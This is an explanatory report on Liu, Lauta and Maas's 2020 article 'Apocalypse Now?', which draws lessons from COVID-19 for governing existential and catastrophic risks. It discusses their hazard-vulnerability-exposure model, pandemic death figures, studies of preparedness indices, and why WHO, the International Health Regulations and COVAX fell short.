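# "Apocalypse Now?": what Liu, Lauta and Maas drew from COVID-19 for the governance of existential and catastrophic risks

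## The article, its question and the terms it uses

*Apocalypse Now?* (2020), an article by the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, examines the COVID-19 pandemic using concepts developed for existential risks. Researchers use this term for the danger of a disaster that could kill everybody or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. COVID-19 was nowhere near that scale, but Liu, Lauta and Maas ask what it can teach about governing existential risks.

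The article fills pages 295 to 310 of the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, volume 11, issue 2, and went online on 9 December 2020. It is part of a themed section on international law and the pandemic, for which Liivoja, Crawford and Buchan wrote a five-page editorial, *International Law in a Time of Pandemic* (2020). The table of contents posted as *New Issue* (2020) lists ten papers in the section. Gian Luca Burci wrote on the International Health Regulations, the binding World Health Organization (WHO) rules under which states report and respond to outbreaks that may cross borders. Natalie Klein wrote on cruise ships, and Martins Paparinskis on legal claims against states. Judging by their titles, the other nine papers deal with legal questions about this pandemic, and only Liu, Lauta and Maas set out to address other kinds of catastrophe.

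Liu, Lauta and Maas all have links to the University of Copenhagen. Liu works there on artificial intelligence and law. According to his university profile, he is interested in how poor governance can contribute to the decline of a civilisation, and sceptical about "one-hit knock-out" threats. Lauta is a professor of disaster and climate law, according to the university's page *Kristian Cedervall Lauta*. Maas took his doctorate in Copenhagen and now studies international institutions for governing AI, the subject of the 2025 book listed in LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*.

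Liu, Lauta and Maas had already written together before the pandemic prompted them to write "Apocalypse Now?". In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), they argued that researchers had concentrated too much on single spectacular events and too little on the slow or indirect ways a civilisation might collapse.

Liu and colleagues draw three lessons. First, they look for possible reasons why international law, international institutions and "other actors" fell short during the pandemic, and ask what those shortfalls show about how resilient or fragile institutions would be when facing an existential risk. Second, they use COVID-19 to test and refine their own "boring apocalypses" model, which explains a disaster by how a hazard interacts with the vulnerabilities and exposures of the society it strikes. Third, they extrapolate some possible futures for the study and governance of existential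 risk. Searches found no readable copy of the full text, so everything attributed to the article here comes from its abstract.

Of these three lessons, one is a diagnosis, one is a test of a theory, and one is closer to a forecast. But each depends at some point on reasoning from something true of a pandemic to something true of another kind of catastrophe. In this report, "transfer" means that step.

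The article's lessons are "initial", as its subtitle calls them. It went online the day after Britain gave its first vaccine dose outside a clinical trial, when most of the deaths were still to come. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict, from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 10.4 million fell in 2021 and 3.3 million in 2023, which together make up 62 percent of the total even without 2022. COVID-19 became the world's leading cause of death in 2021 and had left the top ten by 2023, as Anderson (2026) reported in *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*. An author writing in 2020 could see how governments and institutions behaved at the outset, which is arguably the part that matters most for a sudden catastrophe, but could not know how the pandemic would end or whether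 states would fix the rules afterwards.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition of an existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Liu, Lauta and Maas quote it in their 2018 paper, *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which an anthology later reprinted (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024).

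Bostrom classifies such risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, including people not yet born. Intensity is how badly the outcome affects each person in it. A fatal car crash has the highest intensity for the driver, but its scope is one person and a few relatives. The loss of a famous painting affects every later generation, but only slightly. An existential risk is extreme in both, with "pan-generational" scope and "crushing" intensity.

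The definition covers extinction, but also a collapse from which the survivors and their descendants never recovered. Because the harm must be permanent, nobody living through a collapse could tell whether it was existential. Calling an event existential is therefore partly a prediction about what follows it. A medium-sized disaster could in principle start a chain of events that ends in the worst outcome, and this is roughly where the 2018 paper differs from earlier research. Liu and colleagues largely accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid, but object that other researchers imagined too few ways of reaching them.

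A global catastrophic risk is a looser notion. The 2018 paper quotes a definition that refers to "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", which may fall short of permanent collapse. On this reading, existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks. A weakness of the definition is that it gives no measure of how much damage is "serious".

Definitions of a global catastrophe vary widely. In the introduction to their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković drew no sharp line, but suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not count and one with 10 million would. They gave economic losses of 10 billion and 10 trillion dollars as rough equivalents. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, surveyed the definitions in its statement on the pandemic and found that the research literature more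 often uses a far higher threshold, such as the death of a quarter of the world's population or the collapse of global civilisation. It also cited a definition for biological events that sets no minimum death toll and requires "sustained catastrophic damage" to such things as governments, economies, the stability of societies or global security.

In 2022, the United States Congress adopted a legal definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It covers events consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, but gives no numerical threshold.

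The definitions probably differ partly because people use the term for different purposes. Someone choosing which dangers to research may want a high threshold, since it picks out the disasters from which recovery is in doubt. An official justifying a stockpile or an emergency plan has reason to prefer a lower one, because a threshold of two billion deaths would exclude every disaster the office is likely to face. The scale of possible disasters also has no obvious break at which to set a threshold, and deaths are only one kind of damage. A war that killed few people but destroyed the world's capacity to trade and govern might do more lasting harm than a deadlier epidemic.

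### How large COVID-19 was

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths between 2020 and 2023. WHO estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths over the same years, so about two deaths went unreported for every one reported.

Reported deaths are those that a government attributed to the disease. Excess deaths are the deaths from all causes beyond the number that would have occurred in ordinary years. They include people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis and people who died because hospitals were full or treatment had stopped. Some of the gap between the two figures may be deliberate. More than half of the world's governments may have manipulated their official figures to hide the true toll, according to a study described in King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026).

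The excess-death figure is the better guide to the size of the disaster as a whole, though it is a modelled estimate and has grown as it has come to cover a longer period. An earlier WHO estimate, reported in CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years*, covered only 2020 and 2021.

About 7.8 billion people were alive in 2020. The share who died is then a simple division:

- Reported deaths: 7.0 million ÷ 7,800 million = 0.0009, or 0.09 percent, about one person in 1,100.
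- Excess deaths: 22.1 million ÷ 7,800 million = 0.0028, or 0.28 percent, about one person in 350.

A quarter of 7.8 billion is 1.95 billion. Against that figure, and against the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković thought sufficient, the pandemic looks like this:

| Measure, 2020–2023 | Deaths | Compared with 10 million deaths | Compared with 1.95 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 7.0 million | 70 percent | 0.4 percent |
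| Excess deaths | 22.1 million | 221 percent | 1.1 percent |

Whether COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by the lower standard depends on which deaths are counted. Reported deaths fall short of 10 million, but excess deaths exceed 20 million, according to a statistical estimate that did not exist when Liu and his co-authors were writing. The pandemic clearly did not meet the higher standard. Excess deaths would have had to be 88 times as numerous to reach a quarter of humanity, and no plausible correction to the data will close that gap. GCRI had judged early on that COVID-19 was unlikely ever to qualify under definitions of this kind, but thought that both it and the 1918 influenza pandemic could qualify under the definition based on damage to governments and economies.

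COVID-19 also clearly fell short of an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's two dimensions, scope and severity. The pandemic was global, and it was crushing for those it killed and for many of the people close to them. But most survivors could endure it, and later generations will inherit a civilisation with its knowledge, institutions and nearly all of its people intact.

### Why study a smaller disaster

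The usual argument for drawing lessons about existential risk from COVID-19 starts from the lack of better evidence. No existential catastrophe has happened to humanity, and if one did, there might be nobody left to study it. Global catastrophes on the stricter definitions are also very rare. Researchers can build models and run exercises, but for evidence of how governments act under real pressure, they have to study disasters that people survived. This argument is a reply to the obvious objection that an event which killed one person in 350 can have little to do with one that might kill everybody.

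COVID-19 reveals very little about the physical effects of more extreme disasters, such as how crops would fare under a darkened sky after a nuclear war. It is better evidence about conduct that every global emergency calls for in some form. Governments receive a warning and either act on it or wait, and they share what they know or withhold it. An international body with limited powers tries to coordinate countries that are competing for the same supplies. Even here, the inference can be wrong in either direction. A far deadlier threat might break institutions that were only strained in 2020, or it might frighten governments into acting much faster than they did then.

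Others had begun to read the pandemic in this way months before the article appeared. In March 2020, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) drew on conversations with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Axios saw the clear failure to prepare for an improbable but very damaging threat as a bad sign for a century in which such risks would grow. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a forum post written a few months into the pandemic, asked how well humanity would handle a real existential risk, judging by its response so far, and tentatively answered "not very well".

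The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, where Lauta had been a visiting scholar in 2017, was more careful about the difference in scale. In May 2020 it restated its view that COVID-19 was not the kind of risk that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. It said the pandemic had nonetheless exposed a lack of preparedness for a range of catastrophic risks, including climate change and nuclear war, and that it was treating the crisis as a "vital case study". The centre added that it meant to "assert our resilience", not to play down the harm.

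The judgement that societies were unprepared has better support than the judgement that they were resilient. Civilisation may have come through COVID-19 more because of the nature of the virus than because of anything people did, since a disease that kills a small fraction of those it infects does not test whether a society can survive. The evidence of poor preparation does not depend on luck in the same way. Exercises and official risk assessments had identified the danger beforehand, and CSER's *Lessons from COVID-19* describes natural pandemics as arguably among the global catastrophic risks for which societies are best prepared.

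## Hazard, vulnerability and exposure: the model and its test by COVID-19

In the 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues write the "boring apocalypses" model as a formula:

Existential Risk = Hazard * Vulnerability * Exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as a virus. Vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is the interface through which the hazard reaches that weakness. Liu and colleagues also call a hazard "what kills us", a vulnerability "how we die", and exposure the medium between them.

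Liu, Lauta and Maas took the division of risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure from disaster studies, along with their first example, a major earthquake. Such an earthquake is a risk only if its shaking can bring down a society's buildings or institutions, and if these stand in an earthquake zone. Nobody can stop the earthquake, but people can build more strongly or build elsewhere.

In an example with invented numbers, a country of 10 million people has a 10 percent chance each year of an outbreak of a new virus (the hazard). An outbreak would infect 60 percent of the population (the exposure) and kill 1 percent of those infected (the vulnerability). Multiplying the population by these three figures gives the expected number of deaths per year: 10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 6,000.

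| Invented policy | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 6,000 |
| Halve the chance of an outbreak | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 3,000 |
| Halve the death rate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 3,000 |
| Do both | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 1,500 |

Halving the death rate saves as many lives as halving the chance of an outbreak. A government that worked only on preventing outbreaks would miss the first option, which might cost less.

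Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that the other two factors hardly matter. One of their examples is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes the region around Earth uninhabitable. In the terms of the table, exposure and vulnerability would both equal 1, and policy could reduce only the hazard.

In the "boring" cases, at the other end of the scale, a collapse still needs a trigger, but Liu and colleagues think an insignificant event, or many of them, could suffice if the society is fragile enough. They draw on historians of civilisational collapse, including Niall Ferguson, who compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that one more grain of sand can bring down. Liu and colleagues call such indirect paths "potentially more likely" than the spectacular ones, but give no estimate of either probability. The historical cases are all regional, and the paper extends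 them to a global collapse by arguing that formerly separate civilisations have now merged into one.

### The kinds of vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Three of their four categories match concepts that lawyers use to assign responsibility.

| Category | Source of the vulnerability | Legal counterpart | Example in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
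| Ontological | Human existence itself | None | Ageing; the need for food, water and air |
| Passive | A failure to act | Omission | The lack of an asteroid defence programme |
| Active | Action without enough care | Negligence | Worldwide reliance on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Intention | Nuclear missiles ready for launch on a warning that may be false |

They then divide the passive and active categories into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. Built vulnerabilities lie in infrastructure and technology, such as a security flaw in a computer chip used worldwide. Institutional vulnerabilities come from the top down, for instance when nobody coordinates the response to a known danger. Cultural vulnerabilities come from the bottom up, through habits and attitudes such as distrust of the authorities. Liu and colleagues expect law and policy to be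 able to do more about vulnerabilities further down the table.

Their categories of exposure parallel those of vulnerability, but they use "indirect" and "direct" in place of passive and active, and separate exposures of society from exposures of nature. Living on a planet with supervolcanoes is an ontological exposure. Deforestation is a direct exposure of nature. Their best example of a knowing exposure is New Orleans, which the United States government spent billions rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina although the city remained unsafe. People stay in dangerous places for reasons of culture, history or income, and Liu and colleagues expect the same of governments and societies at every scale.

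The boundaries between categories are less clear than they appear in the tables. The paper uses a physics experiment first as an example of an overwhelming hazard and later as an example of exposure, reasoning that somebody decides to run it. It classes commercial travel networks as a cultural vulnerability, though they look like a textbook case of exposure. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability is thin.

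Liu, Lauta and Maas warn that concentrating on hazards could leave humanity more fragile. Politicians unwilling to attempt harder reforms may settle for a simple technical fix that provides only "symbolic" safety. A society might defeat a pandemic and then succumb to social strife decades later. They accept that their own remedy carries a similar danger, since attempts to reduce vulnerabilities could create new ones.

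### Sorting the pandemic into the categories

Liu and colleagues do not name their refinements to the model in the abstract of "Apocalypse Now?", so the application below is this report's reconstruction from the 2018 categories.

The hazard was the virus, which was much the same everywhere at any given time, apart from differences between variants, but the harm it did varied widely between countries. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues estimated in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) that it killed 3.4 of every 1,000 people it infected up to September 2021. Their national estimates ranged from 0.49 per 1,000 in Singapore to 16.56 in Portugal, a 34-fold difference.

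The age profile of a country's population accounted for 46.7 percent of the variation in the fatality ratio, most of what researchers could explain, though the uncertainty interval was wide, at 18 to 68 percent. Ageing is on the 2018 list of ontological vulnerabilities, so the largest known source of vulnerability to this virus was of the kind that Liu and colleagues think law can do least about. Governments can still shield older people from the virus.

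The clearest institutional example is that governments often left open the gaps that pandemic exercises had exposed, as CSER noted. This inaction fits both passive and active vulnerability. It looks passive because it is an omission, but the 2018 paper gives failure to coordinate against a known risk as an example of active institutional vulnerability, and reserves the passive kind for something closer to not wanting to know.

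The American response includes more clearly active cases. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) describes states that followed different control strategies, official rules that delayed diagnostic testing early on, and mixed messages that may have reduced compliance.

Intentional vulnerability is harder to find. Some governments may have deliberately falsified their death figures, leaving people worse informed. But they would presumably have done so to avoid blame, and under the 2018 definition a vulnerability is intentional only if somebody maintains it on purpose.

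Exposure depended partly on geography. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, all islands, were among the four countries with the lowest age-adjusted excess mortality in the high-income group that Ledesma and colleagues examined. European Union countries deliberately kept some exposure by leaving borders open to health workers and people seeking care, and by accepting patients from countries whose hospitals were overwhelmed. Closing those borders completely might have reduced exposure but increased vulnerability.

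Vaccines are relevant to the warning about technical fixes because Liu and colleagues gave better vaccine production as an example of one in 2018. Bollyky and colleagues found that, among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, vaccination rates were higher where people trusted one another and their government more, and where there was less corruption. The effect of vaccines therefore depended partly on social conditions. This supports the claim that a technical fix may not be enough, but not the stronger claim that working on the hazard makes a society more fragile.

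### Preparedness, trust and deaths

If vulnerability matters as much as the model implies, countries with fewer weaknesses should have suffered less from COVID-19. Researchers could test this with existing measures. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on broader conditions such as the quality of government. WHO's Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review of a country's defences against disease.

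Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They started with estimates of infections and fatality ratios already corrected for under-reported deaths. They then adjusted the infection rates for factors including season, altitude, population density and income, and the fatality ratios for factors including age, body weight and smoking. Finally, they looked for associations between the remaining differences across countries and a range of national characteristics.

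Neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was associated with adjusted infection rates or fatality ratios. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but were also low on both outcomes. Trust was associated with lower infection rates, but not with fatality ratios. If the link were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 percent. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3 percent.

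Bollyky and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causes, so the second number should not be read as a forecast. Low trust between people went together with income inequality and corruption, either of which might explain part of the association. About 60 percent of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

A year later, Ledesma and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about preparedness. For each of 183 countries, they divided estimated excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number of deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for that age. A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many excess deaths as expected for its age structure.

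Before the age adjustment, countries with higher GHS scores had slightly higher excess mortality, but the correlation (0.11) was not statistically significant. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. When national income was also taken into account, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. The reported p-value for this estimate, 0.0015, is slightly above the study's corrected threshold of 0.0009, although the corrected confidence interval excludes zero.

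The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Under-reporting does not explain the disagreement, because both studies corrected for it using models from the same institute. One difference is the outcome they measured. Bollyky and colleagues examined infections and the fatality ratio separately, and a modest benefit in each could be too small to detect but still show up in total deaths.

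The order of the calculations probably matters as well. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the outcomes before comparing them with preparedness. Rich countries tend to be better prepared, so removing the effect of income first can also remove some of the benefit of preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues put income and preparedness into one regression, which avoids this problem.

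But their own result also depends on the choice of excess-death estimates, because the association with the overall index disappeared when they used those of WHO or *The Economist* instead. They point out that these alternatives rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would make countries that count deaths poorly look better than they should. The original estimates use statistical models to fill gaps in the records, and this may have produced some of the association. The GHS Index website notes that some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, though the team did publish the checks that went against its result.

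One part of the index, the "risk environment", held up with all three sets of estimates. It includes government effectiveness, social inclusion and public confidence in government. It might explain the American case. The United States ranked first in the world on the index as a whole, but only 30th of 57 high-income countries on risk environment and 41st on age-adjusted excess mortality.

Later research has made the picture more complicated:

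- **Timing.** Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 the correlation was −0.55.
- **Missing data.** Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, returned to the problem that better-prepared countries also count better. With a correction for this, Ledesma (2024) associates each 10 percent rise in the index with a 13.5 percent lower infection rate after 100 days and a 9.1 percent lower one after 300. That contradicts the null result of Bollyky and colleagues on infections, at least for the first year.
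- **Islands.** The New Zealand-based Public Health Communication Centre describes research in which higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality, but only outside islands. Within islands there was no meaningful relationship.
- **Wealth.** Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly records. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association weakened once they separated advanced from emerging economies.

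Jang and colleagues conclude that the index may indicate a country's broader capacity better than it predicts deaths among similar countries. Their sample leans towards richer countries, and splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any association harder to detect, so they have not shown that preparedness is useless. The two components that stood out in their analysis were early detection and, again, risk environment.

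They also found that, even without counting official COVID-19 deaths, emerging economies had a median of about 10 percent more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while advanced economies had almost no extra deaths. Jang and colleagues attribute the extra deaths to disrupted health care and wider strain. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* suggests that most of the similar deaths in the first wave were COVID-19 deaths that nobody recorded. If so, much of the weakness was in how countries counted deaths rather than in how their health systems held up under pressure.

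Together, these studies moderately support the idea that the condition of a society affects how many people a virus kills. The evidence is better for broad conditions such as trust and effective government than for laboratories and written plans, although Bollyky and colleagues found no association for the risk environment component or for government effectiveness.

### What one pandemic can test

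None of this tests the model much, because a test needs a prediction that could have turned out wrong. Once a disaster is over, almost any feature of it can be classed as a hazard, a vulnerability or an exposure, and the categories are broad enough that some features fit two of them.

The most natural prediction is that vulnerability and exposure contribute at least as much to disasters as hazards do. Comparing countries during COVID-19 cannot settle this, because they all faced roughly the same virus, so differences between them must come from vulnerability, exposure or chance. To compare the effect of the hazard with that of vulnerability, researchers would need to see how similar societies fared against viruses of very different severity.

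The pandemic also did not produce the sort of collapse that gives the model its name, even though a moderate hazard hit a closely connected world with many known weaknesses. That is some evidence against the view that a small shock could make civilisation collapse. The evidence is weak, because Liu and colleagues are thinking of processes that may take decades, and damage to public trust or finances could still make a later disaster worse. However, an account that allows so much time is difficult to refute.

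Taking the formula literally raises further problems. Vulnerability has no agreed unit, and two competent teams using death estimates from the same institute disagreed about whether one well-known index captured it. The factors also affect each other. In the invented example, suppose halving infections kept hospitals from overflowing, so that the death rate fell from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Expected deaths would drop from 6,000 to 2,400. A planner who treated the factors as independent would expect 3,000 deaths and so undervalue the policy. The hazard can change too, since more infections give a virus more chances to mutate.

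An average can be misleading, particularly for existential risk. A 10 percent yearly chance of losing 60,000 people and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing 6 million both give 6,000 expected deaths per year. In the invented country of 10 million, the first would be a bad epidemic, while the second would kill most of the population.

Liu and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They explain in a note to the 2018 paper that the formula is "not a mathematically valid equation" and only expresses how the variables relate. It is meant to widen the range of policies people consider, especially adaptation, which can begin before anyone knows which hazard is coming. The International Science Council's briefing note *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) pairs hazards with vulnerabilities and exposures in much the same way, so others evidently find the scheme useful.

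On that defence, the model is useful if it leads people to good policies they would otherwise have missed. Public trust is a plausible example from COVID-19, since a list of dangerous pathogens would leave it out. However, Bollyky and colleagues identified the role of trust through ordinary public health research, and they recommend investing in risk communication and community engagement without using the model. The model also gives no way to rank the factors it identifies. It covers greeting customs, staple crops and nuclear launch procedures, and a government with a limited budget would still need separate estimates of how much each contributes to the danger and what it would cost to change.

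## Why international law and institutions fell short

The article's first lesson concerns the institutional vulnerabilities that COVID-19 exposed in international law. Liu and colleagues do not explain these "limits and shortfalls" in the abstract, but other international lawyers offered explanations in the same year. Most began with the International Health Regulations, which states had rewritten in 2005, after an outbreak of the related disease SARS, to deal with this kind of event.

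### The alarm procedure and its first ten weeks

Under the 2005 text, a government that learns of a suspicious outbreak must answer four questions. Could it seriously affect public health? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also pick up reports from others, such as journalists or doctors, and ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

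WHO's Director-General next convenes a committee of outside experts, who advise on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General decides, and issues temporary recommendations on matters such as quarantine and travel. Hartwig pointed out in *The Coronavirus Challenges the International Order* (2020) that the declaration has no legal consequences in itself and that the recommendations are not binding. A government that restricts travel much more than WHO recommends must explain its reasons, but WHO cannot stop it.

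| Date | Days since 31 December | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| 11 January 2020 | 11 | Scientists publish the genome of the virus |
| 20 January | 20 | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | 23 | The expert committee ends a two-day meeting divided, and WHO declares no emergency; China quarantines Wuhan |
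| 30 January | 30 | WHO declares an emergency |
| 29 February | 60 | WHO repeats its advice against most travel restrictions |
| 11 March | 71 | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |

Accounts differ on how WHO first learned of the outbreak. Hartwig writes that China informed WHO on 31 December, but according to WHO's own chronology, its office in China found a notice about the cases on a Wuhan health authority's website. WHO asked for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, apparently later than the rules allow.

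In *The WHO in the Age of the Coronavirus*, the New York University law professor José Alvarez (2020) described China's early reporting as slow and, it seemed, deliberately obscure, particularly about whether the virus spread between people. He also thought WHO had to answer the charge that it failed to challenge what China told it. The drafters of the 2005 rules had given WHO access to other sources for this situation.

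The committee's division on 23 January delayed the warning by another week. It is hard to say how much that week mattered, because governments did so little with the warning once they had it. On 30 January, WHO knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. By 11 March, when it called the outbreak a pandemic, it had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the Regulations, and Hartwig thinks WHO used it to shock governments that were still neglecting the danger. Many governments imposed strict measures in the following days, although they may have been responding more to the overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy than to the word.

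Most governments also ignored WHO's advice on travel. WHO thought border closures would do more harm than good, partly by making it harder to move staff and equipment. Danchin, Farrall and colleagues (2020) largely agreed in *The Pandemic Paradox in International Law*. They argued that the American restrictions announced at the end of January accelerated the spread of the virus, because the restrictions kept out foreigners but still let citizens return without adequate checks.

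But Australia and New Zealand, two of the rich countries with the fewest excess deaths for their age structure, closed their borders and quarantined the people they did let in. This complicates the case for giving WHO more power. If its advice against travel restrictions had been binding in early 2020, the border closures might have broken international law.

### Five disorders, and who is to blame for them

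Alvarez traced WHO's failures to five problems that he thinks it shares with other expert-run organisations in the United Nations system. These organisations depend too heavily on states, rely on persuasion instead of enforcement, declare emergencies inflexibly, lack regular procedures for working with other international bodies, and develop the usual bad habits of bureaucracies.

WHO's dependence on states helps to explain how it acted in January 2020. States appoint its officials and hold them accountable, so the officials hesitate to use information from other sources, especially to contradict a government. Alvarez also mentions an old proposal for a committee of non-state groups within the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions. Airlines, for instance, can help or undermine WHO's travel advice but have no direct part in governing the organization.

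Alvarez compares enforcement of the health rules with enforcement of international aviation standards. Nobody punishes countries for ignoring either, but airlines and national authorities have commercial reasons to follow the aviation standards. Governments have commercial reasons not to report an outbreak, since other countries may stop buying their goods or admitting their citizens. WHO had no procedure for checking in real time whether governments were meeting their obligations, and outsiders had to rely on the press.

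WHO can only declare an international emergency or not declare one, which gives governments more reason not to report outbreaks. A government that reports even a small cluster of cases risks the full economic consequences of a declaration. WHO had declared six emergencies by July 2020, and critics thought some declarations came too late and others too early. Reviews of earlier emergencies had suggested graded alerts, perhaps like a traffic light. A lower first level would do less economic harm to the reporting country, and WHO could use it while the evidence was still uncertain, as it was on 23 January 2020.

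For the first weeks of the outbreak, WHO's bureaucratic habits matter more than the lack of cooperation between international bodies. Alvarez suggests that WHO officials may have praised China because it was more open than it had been about SARS, when they should have kept up the pressure. He also thinks an organisation run by public health professionals may be slow to accept precautions that nobody has yet tested rigorously. The lack of cooperation left WHO with little to say about whether the quarantine of Wuhan was compatible with human rights law, or how to weigh health against trade.

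Hartwig puts more of the blame on governments. He argues that member states guarded their sovereignty, refused WHO further powers and kept it short of money, so it is unfair of them to blame the organisation for the results. He compares its total budget of $4.4 billion with the trillions that governments were spending on the pandemic and its economic effects. Alvarez points out that the 2005 rules oblige every country to build systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks, but provide no dedicated money for countries that cannot afford them.

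The timeline supports Hartwig's view better for February than for January. After 30 January, governments had a formal warning and were responsible for failing to act on it. During January, WHO had the legal power to question China's account but used it cautiously. A braver Director-General might have done more under the same rules, at the risk of losing the cooperation China was offering.

The United Nations Security Council's response suggests that stronger legal powers would not have been enough. Unlike WHO, the Council can impose binding obligations on states. Yet it first met to discuss the pandemic on 9 April, ten weeks after WHO's declaration, and did not adopt a resolution until 1 July, when it demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda. Danchin and colleagues blame the delay on a quarrel between China and the United States, both of which have veto power, over what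 to call the virus and how to describe the early response to it.

Countries that usually cooperate closely also put their own interests first. Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective suits in early March, and lifted the ban only when the European Union introduced its own controls on exports to the rest of the world. According to Hartwig, governments mostly coordinated by watching and copying one another. As a result, very different countries adopted similar policies, including lockdowns in places where people could not afford to stay at home.

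Some failures came from preparing for the wrong disease rather than from a lack of cooperation. Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, found that many governments had planned and rehearsed for pandemic influenza, and some of their plans advised against masks and border closures. Britain based its early response on influenza scenarios although it had also held exercises for a coronavirus. Better international rules would have done little about this, since WHO's own preparedness programme was also biased towards influenza.

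### Vaccine sharing through COVAX

COVAX was a joint purchasing scheme run by WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research. Countries would buy from a shared portfolio of candidate vaccines, so that no country depended on a single vaccine that might fail. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries and territories. COVAX initially aimed to cover the most vulnerable fifth of each participant's population before any participant received more doses.

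COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. This left it more than a billion doses short in 2021, the deadliest year of the pandemic. It had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

COVAX fell short for two main reasons. Rich governments got ahead of it in the queue by signing their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several times the doses they needed. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in spring 2021 India kept that company's vaccines for its own population as infections surged. Neither decision broke the International Health Regulations (2005), which had no rules on how to divide scarce vaccines. Countries that joined COVAX could still buy directly from manufacturers.

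Self-interest explains much of this, but COVAX also had to raise money and negotiate contracts in the middle of the emergency. A scheme that already had funding and contracts in January 2020 could have joined the queue for doses much earlier. COVAX still helped many of the poorest countries, which would otherwise have had to compete for doses on their own.

### Was the law at fault, or its use?

Other parts of the response went well. A Chinese-led team published the virus's genome 11 days after WHO learned of the outbreak, and laboratories abroad began using it to design vaccines and tests almost at once. Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after the genome came out. WHO brought researchers together to agree on urgent questions and share data, which Alvarez thinks no other organisation could have done.

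The publication of the virus's genetic sequence is better evidence for the strength of science than of international law. The International Health Regulations did not expressly require anybody to publish genetic sequences, and Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before a sequence was published. Researchers had their own reasons to share, including recognition and the chance to build on one another's work. Governments cooperated much less when they had to accept a disadvantage for the benefit of others, by reporting an outbreak or letting vaccines leave the country.

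The places that contained the virus show that the warning came early enough to be useful. New Zealand went 102 days in 2020 without detecting local transmission. South Korea and Taiwan traced and isolated infected people, and Taiwan did so without being a member of WHO. Governments elsewhere could have acted on much the same information. But Alvarez notes that even New Zealand depended on other countries' success, and few countries can control arrivals as easily as an island.

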